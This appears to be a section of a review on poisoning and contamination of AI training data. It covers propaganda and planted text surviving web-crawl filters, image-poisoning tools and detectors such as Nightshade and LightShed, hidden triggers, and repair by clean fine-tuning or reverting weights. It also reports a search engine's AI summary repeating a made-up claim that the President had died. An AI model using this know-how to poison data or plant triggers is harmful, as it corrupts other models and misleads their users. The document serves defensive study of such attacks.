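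Text on a website may never be archived or, if it is, may still not end up in a training set. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined these stages separately for Russian and Chinese propaganda. It first searched the web archive Common Crawl for the material. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model could continue the article word for word.

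| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| English-language site of the Pravda network | about 40,000 pages by November 2025 | no large-scale test, because most pages are newer than the model's training data |
| "Reliable Russian News" | nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 | not reproduced |
| One RT article about biological laboratories in Ukraine | at least 17 copies from 2023 | reproduced almost word for word |
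| Sites of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | many pages, but those checked had no article text | not reproduced |

This test found no trace of ten thousand archived pages, but it did find a trace of one article with 17 copies. The Glassbridge articles were missing from the archive because they load through scripts that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. Press releases on the same sites load without these scripts, and the model could reproduce one of them almost word for word.

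A model that can continue an article in this test has almost certainly trained on the text, but possibly on a copy from another website. A model may also train on an article without memorising it, so the result for "Reliable Russian News" doesn't prove that Meta's filters removed those pages. Even a model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when a user asks a question. DFRLab expects that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers, but its audit doesn't measure any such effect.

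Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would survive from web page to training set. They simulated the process on archived pages and posted nothing on the web. About 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages had a section where visitors can post text. If planted text was on such a page, it had a 71.9% chance of surviving the step that extracts plain text. The filters for format, language and quality then let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them. Multiplying all five numbers gives

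0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of all pages. This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training dataset. But 0.13% is what would get through if someone planted text on every page that allowed it, so it describes an opportunity and not the amount of poison on the web today.

False text can also reach users without entering any training set. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-generated summary claiming that President Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes this partly to a Reddit group that makes up stories to mislead AI models. The summary most likely drew on pages the search had just retrieved, since the made-up story was recent and the summary combined several sources. A search company can fix such an error by blocking the pages, but that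 would not help if the story were in the model's weights.

Ordinary machine-written text is another kind of exposure, and it matters for model collapse even though nobody means any harm. Estimates of how common it is on the web usually rely on a detector that makes mistakes. If the detector flags a share m of all pages, catches a share r of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the true share is

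(m − f)/(r − f)

Suppose a detector flags 15% of pages and catches 90% of machine-written text. The true share of machine-written pages is about 12% if the detector wrongly flags 5% of human pages, but only about 6% if it wrongly flags 10%. A published percentage therefore means little unless it comes with the detector's false-positive rate on human writing of the same kind.

New human text is also becoming harder to collect. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of the most actively maintained and critical sources in C4, another public training dataset, became fully off limits to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million customers of the web company Cloudflare had chosen to block such crawlers. Blocking crawlers may keep out some poisoned data, but it also reduces the supply of the real data that protects against collapse.

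### Filtering pictures

Shan and colleagues tested several filters on 300 poisoned samples per concept. Image-text matching uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each picture fits its caption, and discards the pairs with the lowest scores. Loss filtering discards the samples on which a clean generator makes the largest errors. A third filter looks for samples with unusual gradients. Recaptioning uses a captioning model called BLIP to replace all the original captions.

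Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the filter flags. Each filter in the table used a threshold at which it also flagged 10% of clean data.

| Defence | Kind of poison | Precision | Recall | Fall in the attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text matching | dirty-label | 91% | 89% | not reported |
| Image-text matching | clean-label | 63% | 47% | less than 4% |
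| Loss filtering | clean-label | 73% | 47% | less than 5% |
| Unusual gradients | clean-label | not reported | less than 32% | not reported |
| Recaptioning | clean-label | does not apply | does not apply | less than 6% |

Image-text matching removes most crude poison. If an attacker planted 1,000 mislabelled samples, about 110 would remain, far fewer than the 500 to 1,000 that the crude attack needs. Filtering is less effective against clean-label poison. A filter with 47% recall leaves 159 of 300 samples, and about 100 were enough to make SDXL fail on a concept 85% of the time.

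The precision figures look better than they would in practice, because precision depends on how common the poison is. If π is the share of poison in the data, R the recall and F the share of clean samples that the filter flags, then

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

The filter catches 89% of dirty-label samples and 47% of clean-label ones, and it wrongly flags 10% of clean pairs. At those rates, a precision of 91% for dirty-label poison implies that about half of the test data was poisoned, and a precision of 63% for clean-label poison implies about a quarter. In an update with 100,000 clean pairs and 300 poisoned ones, the same filter would flag 10,000 clean pairs. It would also flag 267 of the poisoned pairs if they were dirty-label, for a precision of 2.6%, or 141 if they were clean-label, for a precision of 1.4%.

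That loss may be acceptable to developers who already discard much of what they collect. Shan and colleagues object that unusual clean samples help a model handle unusual requests, so losing them could do disproportionate harm, though they don't measure this harm.

They also considered watching for sudden changes in how often a word appears. In pairs of random samples of 500,000 captioned pictures, the frequency of more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30% by chance. Adding 300 poisoned samples changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the concepts they attacked. A developer who investigated every 30% change would therefore get many false alarms and miss most attacks.

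Ding and colleagues found the clean-label samples from their implosion experiments even harder to separate from clean data. A CLIP threshold that removes the lowest-scoring half of the poison also removes 21% of the clean pairs. In their largest run, which had 20,000 poisoned pairs and 30,000 clean ones, this would lower the share of poison from 40% to about 30%. The structural part of their Alignment Difficulty score doesn't help either, since it is nearly identical for clean and poisoned samples. They infer from their score that loss filtering must fail too. They did not measure the loss itself, but Shan and colleagues' direct test supports the conclusion.

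### Detectors built for a known tool

All these filters look for bad captions or odd samples, without using any information about how a particular tool alters pictures. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a system on publicly available examples of altered pictures. It first detects whether a picture has been through a known tool, then estimates the alteration and removes it, which restores something close to the original.

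LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy, according to a summary by the University of Cambridge, where the study's first author is a doctoral student. Accuracy counts both missed poison and false alarms, so it isn't directly comparable to the recall of 47%, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. Even if every error were a false alarm, LightShed would wrongly flag about 20 of 100,000 clean pictures, compared with 10,000 for the older filters.

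The older figures remain valid for general filters, but they no longer show how well a developer can detect Nightshade. The newer result comes from LightShed, which learned from examples of tools that were already public, so it may do worse against poison from an unknown method. It also can't correct dirty-label samples, which pair an unaltered picture with a false caption, but image-text matching already catches most of those.

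LightShed also weakens Nightshade as a protection for artists. Shan and colleagues had argued that Nightshade would work even if developers could detect it, because developers would then leave the altered pictures out of their training data, which is what the artists want. But a developer who can remove the alterations no longer has that reason to exclude the pictures. Foerster warns that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without consent.

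A developer may not need a purpose-built system. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can defeat protections of this kind, and that the threat to them is likely to grow as such models improve. Clean-label poison from the known tools is therefore probably much less dangerous to a careful developer today than the experiments of 2023 and 2024 suggest, provided that the developer cleans every picture this way.

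### Filtering text and code

Text filters can't compare the words with an image. They mostly check whether a document looks like good writing or working code, and a document containing false statements can look like either.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with code from Poison Fountain. They examined samples by hand and found that 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. They then ran the code through the filters developed for StarCoder2, a language model for programming, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. If Poison Fountain supplied 1% of the code before filtering, it would supply 0.99% afterwards.

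Filters did better with text from a crawler tarpit, only 16.4% of which survived. But the researchers conclude that the pipelines select documents by their format without checking whether the content is correct, so this success may not last.

The simulation by Graf and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In it, 5.5% of pages with planted text got through all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages that had only ordinary comments, a difference that was not significant. The filters removed most planted text because they remove most pages of this kind, with or without planted text.

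Some developers rewrite web pages before training to improve their quality, and this also happens to filter out some poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from poison consisting of gibberish or repeated instructions. But about two-thirds of false claims kept their meaning, as one would expect, since a good paraphrase preserves what a text claims. Catching such claims would require checking the content, as developers do with synthetic answers to mathematical problems, and there is no quick way to do that for most web text.

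### Training on clean data afterwards

If poison gets through, further training on clean data may not fully repair the model. Shan and colleagues poisoned a copy of Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples for one concept, then trained it on 200,000 clean pictures. The model still failed on that concept 84% of the time.

Shan and colleagues picked the 200,000 clean pictures at random, so few of them would have shown the poisoned concept. "Dog" appears in only about 0.1% of captions, which would give about 200 dogs, and most concepts are rarer and would appear fewer than 80 times. The repair therefore used fewer pictures of the poisoned concept than the attack had. A developer who knew that "dog" was poisoned could train on thousands of correctly captioned dogs, which would probably work much faster. But finding the poisoned word is difficult, because damage to a single concept and its neighbours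 barely changes the model's score on a broad test.

Implosion is much easier to notice but also hard to repair. Ding and colleagues took the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model with 500 concepts poisoned by clean-label samples and fine-tuned it on increasing amounts of clean data. The table shows how often its pictures matched the prompt. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of lost accuracy that the model regained.

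| Clean samples | All concepts | Unpoisoned concepts | Poisoned concepts | Lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.584 | – |
| 5,000 | 0.660 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.712 | 41% |
| 20,000 | 0.715 | 0.734 | 0.696 | 45% |
| 30,000 | 0.733 | 0.718 | 0.748 | 50% |
| Benign model | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | – |

The first 5,000 samples helped more than the next 25,000 combined. After all 30,000, the model had regained only half of what it had lost to 20,000 poisoned samples.

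The comparison with 0.90 may make the repair look worse than it was, because the benign model may never have gone through the same fine-tuning, and models with a single poisoned concept reached only 0.832 on unpoisoned concepts. Measured against 0.832, the repaired model regained about 60% of the lost accuracy on unpoisoned concepts. The main finding still holds, because progress had slowed while accuracy was well below both levels. But the repaired model had received the milder kind of poison, and Ding and colleagues report no repair of the model with 500 dirty-label concepts, which had matched only about a third of its prompts. They also don't say whether the pictures became more attractive again.

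They attribute the slow recovery to entanglement, which leaves a poisoned model with more to relearn than a healthy model had to learn when it was poisoned. Their theory can't confirm this because the score assumes a healthy starting point, and they leave the extension to later work. A simpler explanation is that 30,000 pictures are very few compared with the hundreds of millions from which the original model learned its concepts.

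Results from language models are more hopeful. Graf and colleagues found that ordinary later training can remove much of the effect of harmful content, although DFRLab claims that only full retraining can remove the content from a model's weights. Graf's team trained small language models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, then used clean data to teach the models to follow instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The team had not chosen the clean data to counter the bias, so a targeted repair might remove more of it. But these models are tiny by current standards, and a preference between two companies may be easier to remove than a hidden trigger, which ordinary training data never contradicts.

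### Older weights or older data

Ding and colleagues advise developers to revert to the last version of the model saved before the attack. Loading the old weights takes minutes and restores the model completely, whereas fine-tuning on 30,000 clean samples restored it only partly. Shan and colleagues also see few alternatives to reverting, because methods for making a model unlearn specific data do not yet work well at this scale.

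Reverting to a saved version of the model works only if that version is clean. That is likely after an implosion, because the damage shows up at once and a developer can trace it to the latest update. A single poisoned concept could go unnoticed through several updates, and by then the developer may not know how far back to go. If the poison was in the original training data, no clean version exists. Reverting also erases everything the model has learned since that version was saved. The developer has to find the poison before training on the new data again, or it will cause the same damage.

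Damage from a loop of synthetic data needs a different remedy, because it builds up over generations of models and there may be no single update to undo. An older model would be better in some respects, but a developer who wants recent knowledge can't use it forever. Gerstgrasser and colleagues got their best results by keeping the original real data and including it each time they trained a new model.

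Keeping old data may preserve poison, because any poisoned batch left in the archive will reach every later model trained on it. Clean data collected since then will weaken the effect of false captions about dogs, but probably not the effect of a made-up trigger, which depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

The timing of clean data may matter as much as the amount. Wu, Yu and colleagues limited the side effects of an attack by mixing a single correct picture in with the poison, while Ding and colleagues achieved only a partial repair by adding thousands of clean pictures afterwards. The two experiments differ in many ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence. With emergent misalignment, the reverse seems to be true, since good examples helped more when they came after the bad ones than when they were mixed in with them.

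Developers can prepare for both kinds of damage by saving versions of the model and storing training data in dated batches. The saved versions let them undo a bad update, and the batches let them leave out data from a suspect period and keep the rest. Data from before image and text generators became common is especially valuable against collapse because it contains little machine output. It may still contain poison, since people were publishing propaganda and false captions long before then.
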